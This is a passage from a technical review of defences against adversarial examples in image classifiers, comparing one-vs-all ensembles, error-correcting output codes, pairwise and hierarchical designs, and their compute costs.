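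If ROBIN had the largest usual drop and the single network the smallest, the l2 lead with ResNet-18 would shrink from 1.9 points to about 0.8, and the l-infinity lead of 1.1 points would become a deficit of about the same size. This case is pessimistic, and results from the adversarially trained Dverge models that average probabilities suggest that combined models don't always lose more than single ones. But ROBIN's drop could fall outside the usual range, because the AutoAttack paper tested only single networks and Qian and colleagues used only 10 or 20 PGD steps.

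Part of the l2 gain with ResNets will probably remain under stronger attacks, and most of the 8-point gain with the small convolutional network should too. The l-infinity gain with ResNets is too small to be evidence that ROBIN is more robust.

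## Do error-correcting codes do better than one classifier per class?

ROBIN has only one arm that detects dogs, so if an attack fools that arm, the other nine can do little to correct the error. Engineers solve a similar problem when they send data over noisy lines. They add redundant bits so that the receiver can recover the message even if some bits arrive wrong. Error-correcting output codes (ECOC) apply this idea to classification. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced them to machine learning in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. Later researchers hoped that the redundancy would also protect against adversarial perturbations.

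### Classes as strings of bits

In an ECOC model, every class has its own string of bits, and every position in the strings is a question for one binary classifier. Four classes could have this code:

| Class | Dog? | Cat? | Airplane? | Ship? | Dog or cat? | Dog or airplane? | Dog or ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
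| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model runs all seven classifiers on a picture, joins their outputs into a string, and predicts the class whose string differs from it in the fewest positions.

Suppose an attack on a dog picture fools only the "dog or cat?" classifier. The classifiers then output 1000011, which differs from the dog string in one position, from the airplane and ship strings in three, and from the cat string in five. The model still predicts "dog". If the attack also fools the "dog?" classifier, the output is 0000011, which differs from the dog, airplane and ship strings in two positions each. The three classes tie, and the model has to guess between them.

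Let t be the smallest distance between any two strings in the code. After e wrong answers, the result is e positions from the right string and at least t − e from every other. The right class wins if e is smaller than t − e, so the code can always correct

$$\left\lfloor \frac{t-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong bits. In the example, t is 4 and the code corrects one.

The first four columns alone are the one-vs-all code. Any two of its strings differ in exactly two positions, as 1000 for dog and 0100 for cat do, regardless of the number of classes. With t = 2, the code corrects no errors. A single wrong output can turn 1000 into 0000, which is equally far from the strings for all four classes. ROBIN sometimes still picks the right class when one arm is wrong, because it compares scores instead of bits, but any gain it has must come from something other than error correction.

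Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, took their strings from Hadamard matrices. These are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the positions. Ten rows of a 16-by-16 Hadamard matrix therefore give ten classes a code with distance 8, which corrects three errors. No 16-bit code for ten classes can have a larger distance, because of a limit called Plotkin's bound. For K classes and N bits, it is

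$$t \le \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{K}{K-1} \right\rfloor$$

With ten bits, as many as ROBIN has arms, the bound is 5, which would be enough to correct two errors.

### How many classifiers can one perturbation fool?

The guarantee holds whatever caused the wrong bits, so it also covers attacks. But it doesn't limit how many bits a single perturbation can flip.

An attacker needs at least four wrong bits to defeat the 16-bit code. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 can fool any one classifier, and the directions for different classifiers are perpendicular. Fooling four at once then takes an l2 length of $\sqrt{4}$, or 2. Even with perfectly separate classifiers, correcting three errors only doubles the perturbation the attacker needs. A 64-bit Hadamard code has distance 32, so the attacker needs 16 wrong bits and a perturbation of length 4.

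Real classifiers are unlikely to be that separate. In the 16-bit code, eight classifiers must tell dogs from cats, and a perturbation that makes a dog look more like a cat could push all eight toward the wrong output. Verma and Swami note that coding theory assumes random noise, while adversarial perturbations are not random.

Redundant bits also don't help if their classifiers make the same mistakes. Repeating the one-vs-all code five times raises its distance from 2 to 10, which in theory corrects four errors, but five copies of a dog classifier will tend to fail on the same inputs. A good code therefore needs both its strings and its columns to differ from one another. Swapping the 0s and 1s in a column doesn't count as a difference, because the classifier still separates the same two groups.

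Most neural-network versions replace the nearest string with a smoother rule. With the bits written as 1 and −1, the score of class k is

$$h_k = \sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{kj}\tanh(z_j)$$

where $C_{kj}$ is bit j of the class's string, $z_j$ is the raw score of classifier j, and tanh squeezes that score into the range from −1 to 1. The highest score wins. *HiER-BLS* (2026), which uses such codes against errors in a network's weights, points out that this is the same as choosing the nearest string by ordinary distance, because all the strings have the same length as vectors.

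The smooth rule provides a gradient for both attacks and training, but it loses the guarantee. Suppose the dog and cat strings differ in eight positions. If three of those classifiers are wrong with high confidence, at −1 each, and the other five are right with low confidence, at 0.5 each, the total is −0.5, and cat scores higher than dog even though only three bits are wrong.

### A strong result in 2019

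Verma and Swami tested codes of different lengths on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. They also varied whether one network produced all the bits or separate networks each produced a few. The attack was PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Code | Networks | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all, 10 bits | One | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| Hadamard, 16 bits | One | 86.6% | 9.9% |
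| One-vs-all, 10 bits | Several | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Hadamard, 16 bits | Several | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| Hadamard, 32 bits | Several | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Hadamard, 64 bits | Several | 89.6% | 60.1% |

In the same test, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had 47.0% robust accuracy. The 32-bit model appeared to beat it by ten percentage points, with higher clean accuracy and without the extra computation of adversarial training. The table also seemed to show that a longer code and separate networks each helped little alone but a great deal together.

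### The re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 published defences, including this one, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13, and reduced this one's from 57% to under 5% at the same budget.

They became suspicious because the model still had nearly 40% accuracy at a much larger budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, after which a ten-class model can be right only about 10% of the time. The attack must therefore have missed perturbations that would have fooled the model. Verma and Swami had concluded from the same curve that the attack was working, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

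This happened because the last few steps of the computation were numerically unstable, which masked the gradients. In those steps, the model squeezed each raw score into a fixed range, combined the results, took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between scores. This alone brought accuracy below 20%. They then ran a separate attack toward each of the nine wrong classes, repeated each from five random starting points, and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the model at any step, not just the last. Together, these changes brought accuracy below 5%.

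The comparisons in Verma and Swami's table are therefore unreliable too. The jump from 10.0% to 51.5% could mostly reflect how badly the attack worked on each model rather than how robust the model was.

### An attack on the bits

In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker the harder task of making the model predict one particular wrong class. They also tested a version of the design that was more likely to resist attack, with a separate branch for every bit, although the branches still shared their first six layers.

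Their attack works directly on the raw scores. If $b_i$ is bit i of the target class's string, written as 1 or −1, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 - \lambda \min\left(\min_i 2\,b_i z_i(x+\delta),\; c\right)$$

The inner minimum selects the bit furthest from its target value. The attack moves that bit toward its target until another bit is further from its own, so it changes the string roughly one bit at a time. The constant c sets how confident the final bits should be, and λ balances success against the size of the perturbation.

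On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of 300 pictures, while a version of Carlini-Wagner adapted to the code succeeded on 92.6%. Against an ordinary ten-class network, Carlini-Wagner succeeded on every picture tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the security gain is "quite limited".

Their distortion figures give an estimate of that gain. The figures are in decibels, and a perturbation ten times as large lowers them by 20. The figure was 38.4 for the 16-bit model and 40.0 for the ordinary network, so fooling the coded model took perturbations about 20% larger. With 32 classes of traffic signs and a 32-bit code, the same calculation gives about 50%. Both estimates are rough because they compare averages over different successful attacks, but they are well below the doubling that perfectly separate classifiers would give with 16 bits.

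Verma and Swami also hoped that the model would be unsure about attacked pictures, which would make them easy to detect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the constant c, the model instead gave the wrong class an average probability of 99.3% on successfully attacked pictures, higher than the 90.8% it gave the right class before the attack.

### A shared network with 30 bits

Song, Kang and Tay (2019) tried a different design in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained 30 binary classifiers together, with most layers shared, and added a term to the training loss that is meant to make the classifiers rely on different features. They chose a code whose strings differ from one another in many positions, and whose columns do too.

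On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 85.1% on clean images and 71.6% under PGD at a budget of 0.04. In a separate test with 200 PGD steps at a budget of 0.03, its accuracy was 59.6% without adversarial training and 69.4% with it, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained ResNet-20.

These figures contradict one another, since a larger budget can't make an attack weaker. If accuracy is at most 59.6% at 0.03, it can't be 71.6% at 0.04, so the first attack must have missed perturbations on at least 12% of the pictures. The same attack left Verma and Swami's 16-bit model with 63.1% accuracy, more than the 51.5% they had reported at a smaller budget, before Tramèr and colleagues broke the design. Song and colleagues followed some of Tramèr and colleagues' advice by avoiding the logarithm and using a loss based on score differences. But when they attacked the raw bits directly, accuracy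 was 79.1%, and they suspect they hadn't tuned this attack well.

The figure with adversarial training is also doubtful. The 98 robust models that Bunzel collected average 53.4% at almost the same budget, and a model with under half a million weights is unlikely to beat that average by 16 points. Tramèr and colleagues found that combining several defences with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the training attack was too weak to find the perturbations that mattered.

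An experiment by Song and colleagues still illustrates why a code's columns need to differ. They built a 30-bit code from 15 columns and the same 15 with every bit flipped. The codewords stayed far apart, but each flipped column split the classes the same way as its original, so the model had only 15 distinct binary tasks. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 31.1%.

They also tried classifiers with three or four outputs instead of two. Their theory predicts that these are less robust because each output reveals more about the original class. Qian and colleagues make a similar claim. But accuracy under the attack on the raw bits rose slightly, from 79.1% with two outputs to 80.4% with four. The attack was probably weak, so this is little evidence either way.

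### Optimised codes and learned codes

*Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (Gupta and Amin, 2021) treats the choice of code as an optimisation problem. Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways. The paper's integer program picks the 20 splits that put the two closest strings as far apart as possible, while excluding pairs of splits that are too similar. The resulting code has a minimum distance of 10 and corrects four errors.

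They trained an independent ResNet-18 for every bit, without adversarial training, and compared several codes built from the same kind of network:

| Code | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, 20 bits | About 76% | 24.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| Random dense code | 68.2% | 24.2% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| One-vs-all, 10 bits | 71.3% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

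This is the most direct comparison between one-vs-all and a longer code. It shows that, without adversarial training, independent one-vs-all arms have no robustness at the usual perturbation budget, so ROBIN's robustness must come mainly from its adversarial training.

The advantage of the optimised code is less certain. Perturbations of up to 2/255 cut accuracy from about 76% to 24%, but raising the limit to 8/255 removed only another 7.6 points. We would expect a larger drop if the remaining pictures were just harder to fool. Gradient masking on those pictures is a more likely explanation. Gupta and Amin used 30 steps of PGD from five starting points and left gradient-free attacks to future work.

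In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) train a single network that learns its own code from the pictures and produces all the bits. The training loss pushes both the strings and the columns apart. On CIFAR-10, their most robust version had 84.3% clean accuracy and 14.5% under PGD. Another version had 90.3% and 3.2%, and a standard network had 86.3% and 0%. They don't state the perturbation budget and tested only FGSM and PGD, so these results can't be compared with the others. They didn't use adversarial training, though they suggest combining it with their codes.

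### Independent classifiers under adaptive attacks

Philippon and Gagné tested the codes more carefully. They varied the code length and the number of classifiers that share layers, and ran several versions of PGD with 200 steps, including some modelled on the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. The table shows the robust accuracy of models trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, under the strongest of these attacks with a perturbation size of 0.031.

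| Bits | Code distance | Errors corrected | Groups of four share layers | Pairs share layers | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 | 16 | 7 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 | 32 | 15 | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

With 16-bit codes, making the classifiers independent raised robust accuracy by 25 points. Song and colleagues had found the opposite (71.6% with shared layers and 51.1% with separate ones), but their attack was much less reliable.

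Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits the attacks flipped. When the classifiers shared layers, this was most often the number of positions in which the code's two closest strings differ. The perturbation had probably changed the shared features into those of another class, flipping the output of every classifier that separates the two classes. When the classifiers were independent, the number of flipped bits was usually closer to the minimum needed to change the prediction.

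Using independent classifiers isn't enough if they all perform the same task. An average of 16 independent ten-class networks had almost no robust accuracy. A larger code distance didn't help the independent classifiers either. Their robust accuracy fell as the code grew from 16 to 64 bits, from 27.0% to 16.3% under l2 attacks with a budget of 1.0. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the columns of their longer codes were more alike. Any two columns differed for at least three classes in the 16-bit code, but the minimum was one class in the 64-bit code.

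Even the 26.4% accuracy is probably too high. An ordinary PGD attack left accuracy at 41.1%, and keeping any successful perturbation found along the way, instead of the last one, lowered it to 26.4%. The ordinary attack was finding successful perturbations and then losing them, so it wasn't converging well, and a better attack could find more. Philippon and Gagné also didn't target each wrong class in turn, which had helped Tramèr and colleagues. However, accuracy fell to about zero at a perturbation budget of 0.08, so severe gradient masking is unlikely.

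They then added adversarial training to the 16-bit model with independent classifiers:

| Perturbations in training | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| One for the whole model | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| One for each classifier | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| One for each classifier | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |

Adversarial training adds as much as 18 points but lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points. Perturbations made separately for each classifier, as in ROBIN, work better than shared ones. Shared perturbations did no better with ten steps than with five.

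### Which part of the design matters?

The designs differ in so many ways that no single column of a comparison explains the results:

| Design | Code | Shared layers | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Swami | 32 bits, distance 16 | Within each of several networks | No | 89.1% | 57.4%, later under 5% | Broken by an adaptive attack |
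| Song and colleagues | 30 bits, optimised | Most | No | 85.1% | 59.6% at 0.03 | Weak |
| Song and colleagues | 30 bits, optimised | Most | Yes | Not reported | 69.4% at 0.03 | Weak |
| Gupta and Amin | 20 bits, distance 10 | None | No | About 76% | 16.5% | PGD only |
| Philippon and Gagné | 16 bits, distance 8 | None | No | 85.8% | 26.4% | Several adaptive attacks |
| Philippon and Gagné | 16 bits, distance 8 | None | Yes | 75.2% | 44.2% | Adaptive PGD |
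| Chou and Chen | Learned | Most | No | 84.3% | 14.5%, budget not stated | FGSM and PGD only |

The highest robust accuracies come from the weakest evaluations. Among the results that deserve some trust, the benefit of adversarial training is best supported, since it also appears without an error-correcting code. The benefit of independent classifiers comes next, though their 25-point advantage was measured on models without adversarial training and may shrink under stronger attacks. The benefit of greater code distance has the least support. Increasing the distance from 2 to 10 seemed to help in Gupta and Amin's experiment, but part of that gain looks like gradient masking. In Philippon and Gagné's tests, increasing it from 8 to 32 added 4 to 5 points when classifiers shared layers, but nothing when they were independent.

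It is unknown whether a longer code adds anything once the arms have adversarial training. Philippon and Gagné didn't compare their model with a standalone adversarially trained network. Their 44.2% is close to what Qian and colleagues report for a single ResNet-18 (43.7%) and for ROBIN with ResNet-18 arms (44.8%), but about ten points above ROBIN with small convolutional arms. The networks and attacks differ, so one could argue from these numbers that the code adds nothing or that it adds a great deal.

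Long codes may help less than their distance suggests. With ten classes, a one-vs-all classifier has to separate 9 of the 45 pairs of classes. A classifier that splits the classes five against five has to separate 25, and the classes in each group may have little in common, such as dogs, ships and frogs on one side and cats, trucks and deer on the other. Both classifiers have two outputs, but the second has to keep the images away from far more boundaries between classes. If the model lacks the capacity to learn this robustly, each bit of a long code will be easier to flip, which could cancel the benefit of correcting a few flipped bits.

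A fair test would compare two adversarially trained models with ten arms each, one using the one-vs-all code and the other a ten-bit code of distance 5. Both would have the same architecture, the same number of weights and separate perturbations for each arm, so only the code would differ. The attack should use the raw scores and target each wrong class in turn. Measuring how large a perturbation each arm withstands on its own would also show whether the arms of the distance-5 code are weaker.

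## Does splitting the classes into pairs or into stages help?

Every arm in ROBIN handles images from all ten classes. Qian and colleagues also tried two designs in which most networks handle only a few classes, but neither succeeded. In one, each network separates a single pair of classes. In the other, a first network picks a group of classes and a second picks a class within it.

### A classifier for every pair

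One-vs-one trains a binary classifier for each pair of classes, using only pictures of those two. K classes form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so CIFAR-10 needs 45 classifiers. Each classifier votes for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes wins. Hastie and Tibshirani, who credit this rule to Jerome Friedman, note that two-class problems tend to be easier to learn because only one boundary needs attention. A dog/cat classifier has a simpler task than ROBIN's dog classifier, which must separate dogs from nine other classes. If robustness depended only on how simple each task is, one-vs-one should be more robust than ROBIN.

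The pairwise classifiers are difficult to combine because most of them have not trained on the input's true class. With ten classes, only nine of the 45 classifiers have trained on dogs. Given a dog picture, the other 36 choose between two wrong answers, such as frog and ship, and *Towards Ultimate Accuracy in Quantum Multi-Class Classification* (2026) warns that classifiers may behave unpredictably on classes they have never seen. In *Dynamic classifier selection for One-vs-One strategy*, Galar, Fernández and colleagues (2013) call such classifiers "non-competent" and try to avoid them by selecting classifiers for each input.

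Voting limits the damage from a flipped pairwise classifier, but one flip may be enough to change the result. Suppose dog wins all nine of its comparisons on a dog picture, so no other class can get more than eight votes. Cat may well beat the other eight classes and lose only to dog. Flipping the dog/cat classifier then gives cat nine votes and dog eight. If cat is still short of votes, the attacker can try to flip other cat classifiers, such as cat/frog, which never had adversarial training on dog pictures.

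Voting also discards confidence, so a win with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99, as the textbook chapter *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) points out. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows a region where three classes tie because each beats one rival and loses to the other.

Adding up probabilities avoids most ties, but it gives more influence to the arms that weren't trained on the image's true class. Suppose the image shows a dog, and each of the nine dog arms gives dog a probability of 0.6, for a total of 5.4. Cat gets 0.4 from the dog/cat arm. If the other eight cat arms each give cat 0.99, its total is about 8.3, and the model predicts "cat" even though dog won all nine of its comparisons.

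Qian and colleagues report that one-vs-one lost a lot of clean accuracy, but they give no figures and don't say how they combined the binary classifiers. A plausible cause is that many of the classifiers weren't trained on a given picture's true class. Each classifier also trains on only 10,000 of the 50,000 pictures. Low clean accuracy limits robust accuracy too.

### Linear classifiers gain nothing from pairs

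With linear arms and summed scores, one-vs-one is just another way of writing one-vs-all. Perdomo and Singer give a short proof. Let $f_{ij}(x) = w_{ij} \cdot x + b_{ij}$ be the score of the arm for classes i and j, with positive values favouring i, and let $f_{ji} = -f_{ij}$. The total for class i is then

$$\sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}(x) = \Big(\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\Big) \cdot x + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}$$

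The right side is a single linear score for class i. The 45 pairwise classifiers can therefore be replaced by ten linear scores, one per class, with the same predictions, boundaries and robustness.

The conversion also works in the other direction, by setting each pairwise score to the difference between two class scores. In the earlier linear example, the dog picture at (2, −1) scores 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for airplane. The pairwise scores are therefore 3 for dog over cat, 8 for dog over airplane and 5 for cat over airplane. Adding them up gives dog 3 + 8 = 11 and cat −3 + 5 = 2. Dog's lead over cat has tripled from 3 to 9, but a given perturbation also changes that lead three times as much, so the boundary is still at distance 1.

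Training the pairwise classifiers separately could still produce different weights, and the proof doesn't cover voting or deep networks. Any gain from pairs would have to come from one of these three sources.

### Two stages

Qian and colleagues built their two-stage model from three ResNet-18s, each adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 0.5. The first network separates animals from objects. Pictures it labels as animals go to a second network, which chooses among six animals, and the rest go to a third, which chooses among four objects. The second and third networks are each trained only on pictures from their own group. ROBIN needs ten networks for the same task, and they wanted to know whether three could give a similar gain.

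The attacks targeted the first stage alone, the relevant second-stage network alone, or the first stage and then, if that attack failed, the second. Even these simple attacks reduced the staged classifier's robust accuracy below that of a single ten-class ResNet-18.

The choice of groups determined which stage was weak. When the groups were animals and objects, the first stage was much harder to fool than the second. Qian and colleagues also tried grouping the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five, which puts cats and dogs in different groups. The first stage was then easy to fool, and the whole model was less robust than with animals and objects.

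Regrouping the classes moves difficult boundaries, such as the one between cats and dogs, to another stage, but some network still has to separate those classes. Of the 45 pairs of classes, the animal/object network separates 24, and the second-stage networks separate 15 and 6. With two groups of five, the numbers are 25, 10 and 10.

Errors add up across stages because an attacker needs to fool only one of them. If the first stage picks the wrong group, the second cannot correct it, because its network has no output for the right class. Suppose an attacker can fool the first stage on 20% of pictures and the relevant second-stage network on 30%. The model then fails on between 30% and 50% of pictures, depending on how much the two sets of pictures overlap. If the failures are independent, it fails on 44%.

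Perfect attacks on the separate stages would find every failure without a joint attack, because any perturbation that makes the model wrong must make at least one stage wrong. In ROBIN, by contrast, pushing two arms slightly can change the prediction even when neither push would do so alone.

However, this doesn't explain why the two-stage model did worse than a single network, because a single network also fails if the attacker can cross any one of its boundaries. Either one of the stages was weaker at its own boundaries, or the stages failed on different pictures because they were trained separately. The second-stage networks had only 30,000 and 20,000 training pictures, which may have made them weaker.

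*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes separate attacks on the two stages of an ImageNet model with eight groups. One perturbation changed the coarse label of a car with a person inside from "vehicle" to "clothes". On clean images, the coarse network was 96% accurate and the fine networks were 78% to 90% accurate. If the fine networks were tested only on images that belonged to their group, the whole model classifies only about 75% to 86% of clean images correctly.

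### Protecting the coarse answer

Some applications need only the coarse answer. Qian and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that has to detect dangerous items but need not name them. In other applications, some errors are worse than others. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) cites a finding that leading classifiers became more accurate over five years, but their mistakes did not become less severe.

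Ma and colleagues designed their hierarchical network to prevent errors between groups, such as labelling an animal as a vehicle. It has one coarse network, plus one fine network per group, each with its own adversarial training. It multiplies the coarse and fine probabilities before choosing a class, whereas the model of Qian and colleagues chooses a group first.

The table adds fine-class accuracy to the coarse results given earlier. Those coarse results come from attacks aimed at each class outside the correct group. Each cell lists the single network first and the hierarchical one second. The l-infinity budget is 8/255.

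| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, fine classes | Robust accuracy, fine classes | Robust accuracy, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.3% / 79.8% | 47.7% / 43.8% | 72.0% / 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.7% / 77.8% | 48.9% / 46.8% | 79.8% / 81.2% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 62.0% / 57.5% | 24.1% / 25.8% | 42.2% / 52.3% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, TRADES | 59.3% / 55.4% | 28.4% / 32.8% | 48.0% / 59.0% |

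On CIFAR-10, the hierarchical network had higher robust accuracy than the single network when predicting the group, but lower when predicting the class. Qian and colleagues also found a loss on the fine classes with their two-stage model, but here the loss may be partly because the networks inside the hierarchical model were smaller than the single network. With 25 classes in five groups, the hierarchical network had higher robust accuracy for both group and class. The class accuracies were measured with untargeted 20-step PGD and are probably somewhat too high for both models.

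On the full CIFAR-100, with 20 groups, the hierarchy added almost no robustness on the groups with either TRADES or ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy on the fine classes fell by about ten points in both cases.

Multiplying the probabilities also gives the attacker a second way to change the predicted group, because a very confident fine network in the wrong group can outweigh the coarse network. For the adversarially trained model on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the groups was 30.0% under attacks on the coarse network alone and 24.4% under attacks on the whole model. An application that needs only the group could avoid this problem by using the coarse network's prediction directly, but Ma and colleagues don't report how robust that prediction is on its own.

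### Why coarse answers are harder to change

Even the single ten-class network keeps the right group for 72.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack, but the right class for only 47.7%. Some gap is inevitable because every change of group is also a change of class, but its size depends on which class boundaries are close to the pictures. On six datasets, Tian and colleagues found that attacks mostly confuse classes that look alike or belong to the same group. On STL-10, which also has animal and vehicle classes, attacks almost never made a network classify a dog as a truck. For many pictures, the perturbation budget is enough to reach another class in the same group but not one outside it.

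Untargeted attacks therefore make the coarse answer look safer than it is. Under untargeted PGD, Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained ten-class network still put 87.4% of pictures in the right group, 15 points more than under the aimed attacks.

The advantage of coarse answers also shrinks as the number of groups grows. For single networks with adversarial training, robust accuracy is higher on the groups than on the classes by 24 points with two groups, 18 with five, and about 3 with 20. Similar classes are more likely to end up in different groups when there are more groups. CIFAR-100's groups, for example, separate sharks from whales and buses from streetcars.

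Backgrounds may provide some of the protection. Tian and colleagues gave the digits in MNIST coloured backgrounds, and attacks then mostly made the network mistake a digit for another with the same background. When they put white backgrounds behind the 1,000 test pictures of cats in CIFAR-10, the network withstood attacks on 403 of them, up from 262, but it labelled 155 as vehicles, up from 97.

Having fewer, broader classes to choose from does not always make a model more robust. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) examined models like CLIP after adversarial fine-tuning on fine classes such as "kit fox". These models had poor robust accuracy when choosing among broader classes, and perturbations made to cause errors on the broad classes often caused errors on the fine ones too. This is consistent with the rule that merging a classifier's answers can't make it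 less robust, because these models don't merge their fine answers. They compare the picture with a separate text for each broad class.

### Falling back to a coarser answer

A model can also predict a specific class where that prediction is stable and a broader class elsewhere. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues did this for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024). They also wanted to certify the answers, which means proving, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that no perturbation within the budget can change them.

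The proof uses randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise to the picture many times and records how often the network gives each label to a pixel. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one label has a probability above τ, no perturbation with an l2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can change the smoothed answer. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. An earlier method, from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), gives no answer for pixels where no class reaches the threshold.

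Many of these pixels switch between related classes. If a pixel is labeled "car" in 50% of the noisy copies and "truck" in 40%, neither label reaches 75%, but "vehicle" reaches 90%. Anani and colleagues therefore use a first set of noisy copies to measure the gap between the two most likely classes at each pixel. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label they try to certify. They then test that label on fresh copies, because reusing the first set would invalidate the statistics.

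A method that labelled every pixel "everything" would never have to abstain, so they also measure how informative the certified labels are. With N classes, a correct label that covers G of them scores

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log N}$$

and a wrong or missing label scores 0. A fine label thus scores 1. With 19 classes, a group of four scores 0.53. The table gives the results for 100 pictures from each dataset, without and with the fallback.

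| Dataset | Pixels without a certified label | Average information score |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 7.3% / 5.2% | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| ACDC (driving in adverse conditions) | 21.8% / 16.4% | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| PASCAL-Context (varied scenes) | 20.6% / 16.1% | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff (varied scenes, 171 classes) | 21.7% / 14.2% | 0.52 / 0.54 |

The fallback removes between a fifth and a third of the missing labels, but the information score rises by only 0.01 to 0.02. The new labels are coarse, and some are wrong, because certification proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Both columns use the same network, so the gain comes from merging its answers after training, and only at the pixels that need it.

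The guarantees cover very small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single grey pixel black would exceed the budget of 0.17 for the whole picture. Doubling the noise doubles the budget to 0.34, and the fallback then helps more. On Cityscapes, the fallback cuts the share of pixels without a label from 26% to 15% at this noise level, though the information score is only 0.44.

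## What does the decomposition cost, and what else would the same compute buy?

ROBIN beats a single ResNet-18 by one or two points, but it needs ten ResNet-18s. Whether the gain justifies using ten times the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) depends on what else could be done with that compute.

### The number of networks

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million weights. Only about 5,000 of them are in the output layer, so a network with two outputs takes practically as much compute as one with ten. The table gives the number of networks in each design and, in brackets, their total weights if each is a ResNet-18.

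| Design | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all | 10 (112 million) | 100 (1.1 billion) | 1,000 (11 billion) |
| One-vs-one | 45 (503 million) | 4,950 (55 billion) | 499,500 (5.6 trillion) |
| Shortest possible code | 4 (45 million) | 7 (78 million) | 10 (112 million) |
| Code three times as long | 12 (134 million) | 21 (235 million) | 30 (335 million) |

Every picture passes through all the networks, so the cost of a prediction grows in proportion to their number. The cost of training usually does too, but one-vs-one is an exception. Each of its networks trains on two of the K classes, which is a share 2/K of the pictures if the classes are equally large. One pass through the data for all the networks therefore costs

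$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{K} = K-1$$

times as much as for a single network. This is slightly less than for one-vs-all, but with 1,000 classes the finished model would be hopelessly expensive to run.

The shortest code needs about log₂ K bits but cannot correct any errors. The code three times as long needs slightly more networks than one-vs-all with ten classes, but with 1,000 classes its 30 networks could replace the 1,000 that one-vs-all needs. But each would have to separate two groups of about 500 mostly unrelated classes, which may be hard to learn robustly.

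Adversarial training multiplies all these compute requirements. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. At that rate, ten adversarially trained arms take as much compute as 90 ordinary training runs.

Qian and colleagues point out that the arms can train independently and in parallel, unlike the most successful combined models of the time, whose networks had to train together. With ten machines, ROBIN takes no longer to train than one network, though the total compute is unchanged. Adding an eleventh class later would take more than training one new arm, because the ten old arms would not have been trained on pictures of that class.

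### Sharing layers

A single network can make all the binary predictions through separate outputs, as in Kanai and colleagues' one-vs-all loss. This removes nearly all the extra weights, but the binary classifiers are no longer independent. Independence accounted for most of the robustness of Philippon and Gagné's 16-bit models that were not adversarially trained. It is unknown how much independence matters with adversarial training.

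The arms could also share only their early layers. A ResNet-18 has four stages that take about equal amounts of computation, but the last one holds three quarters of the weights. If ten arms share the first three stages, a prediction takes about 3.2 times as much computation as with one ResNet-18, instead of ten times as much. The model still has 87 million weights, compared with 112 million for ten separate arms.

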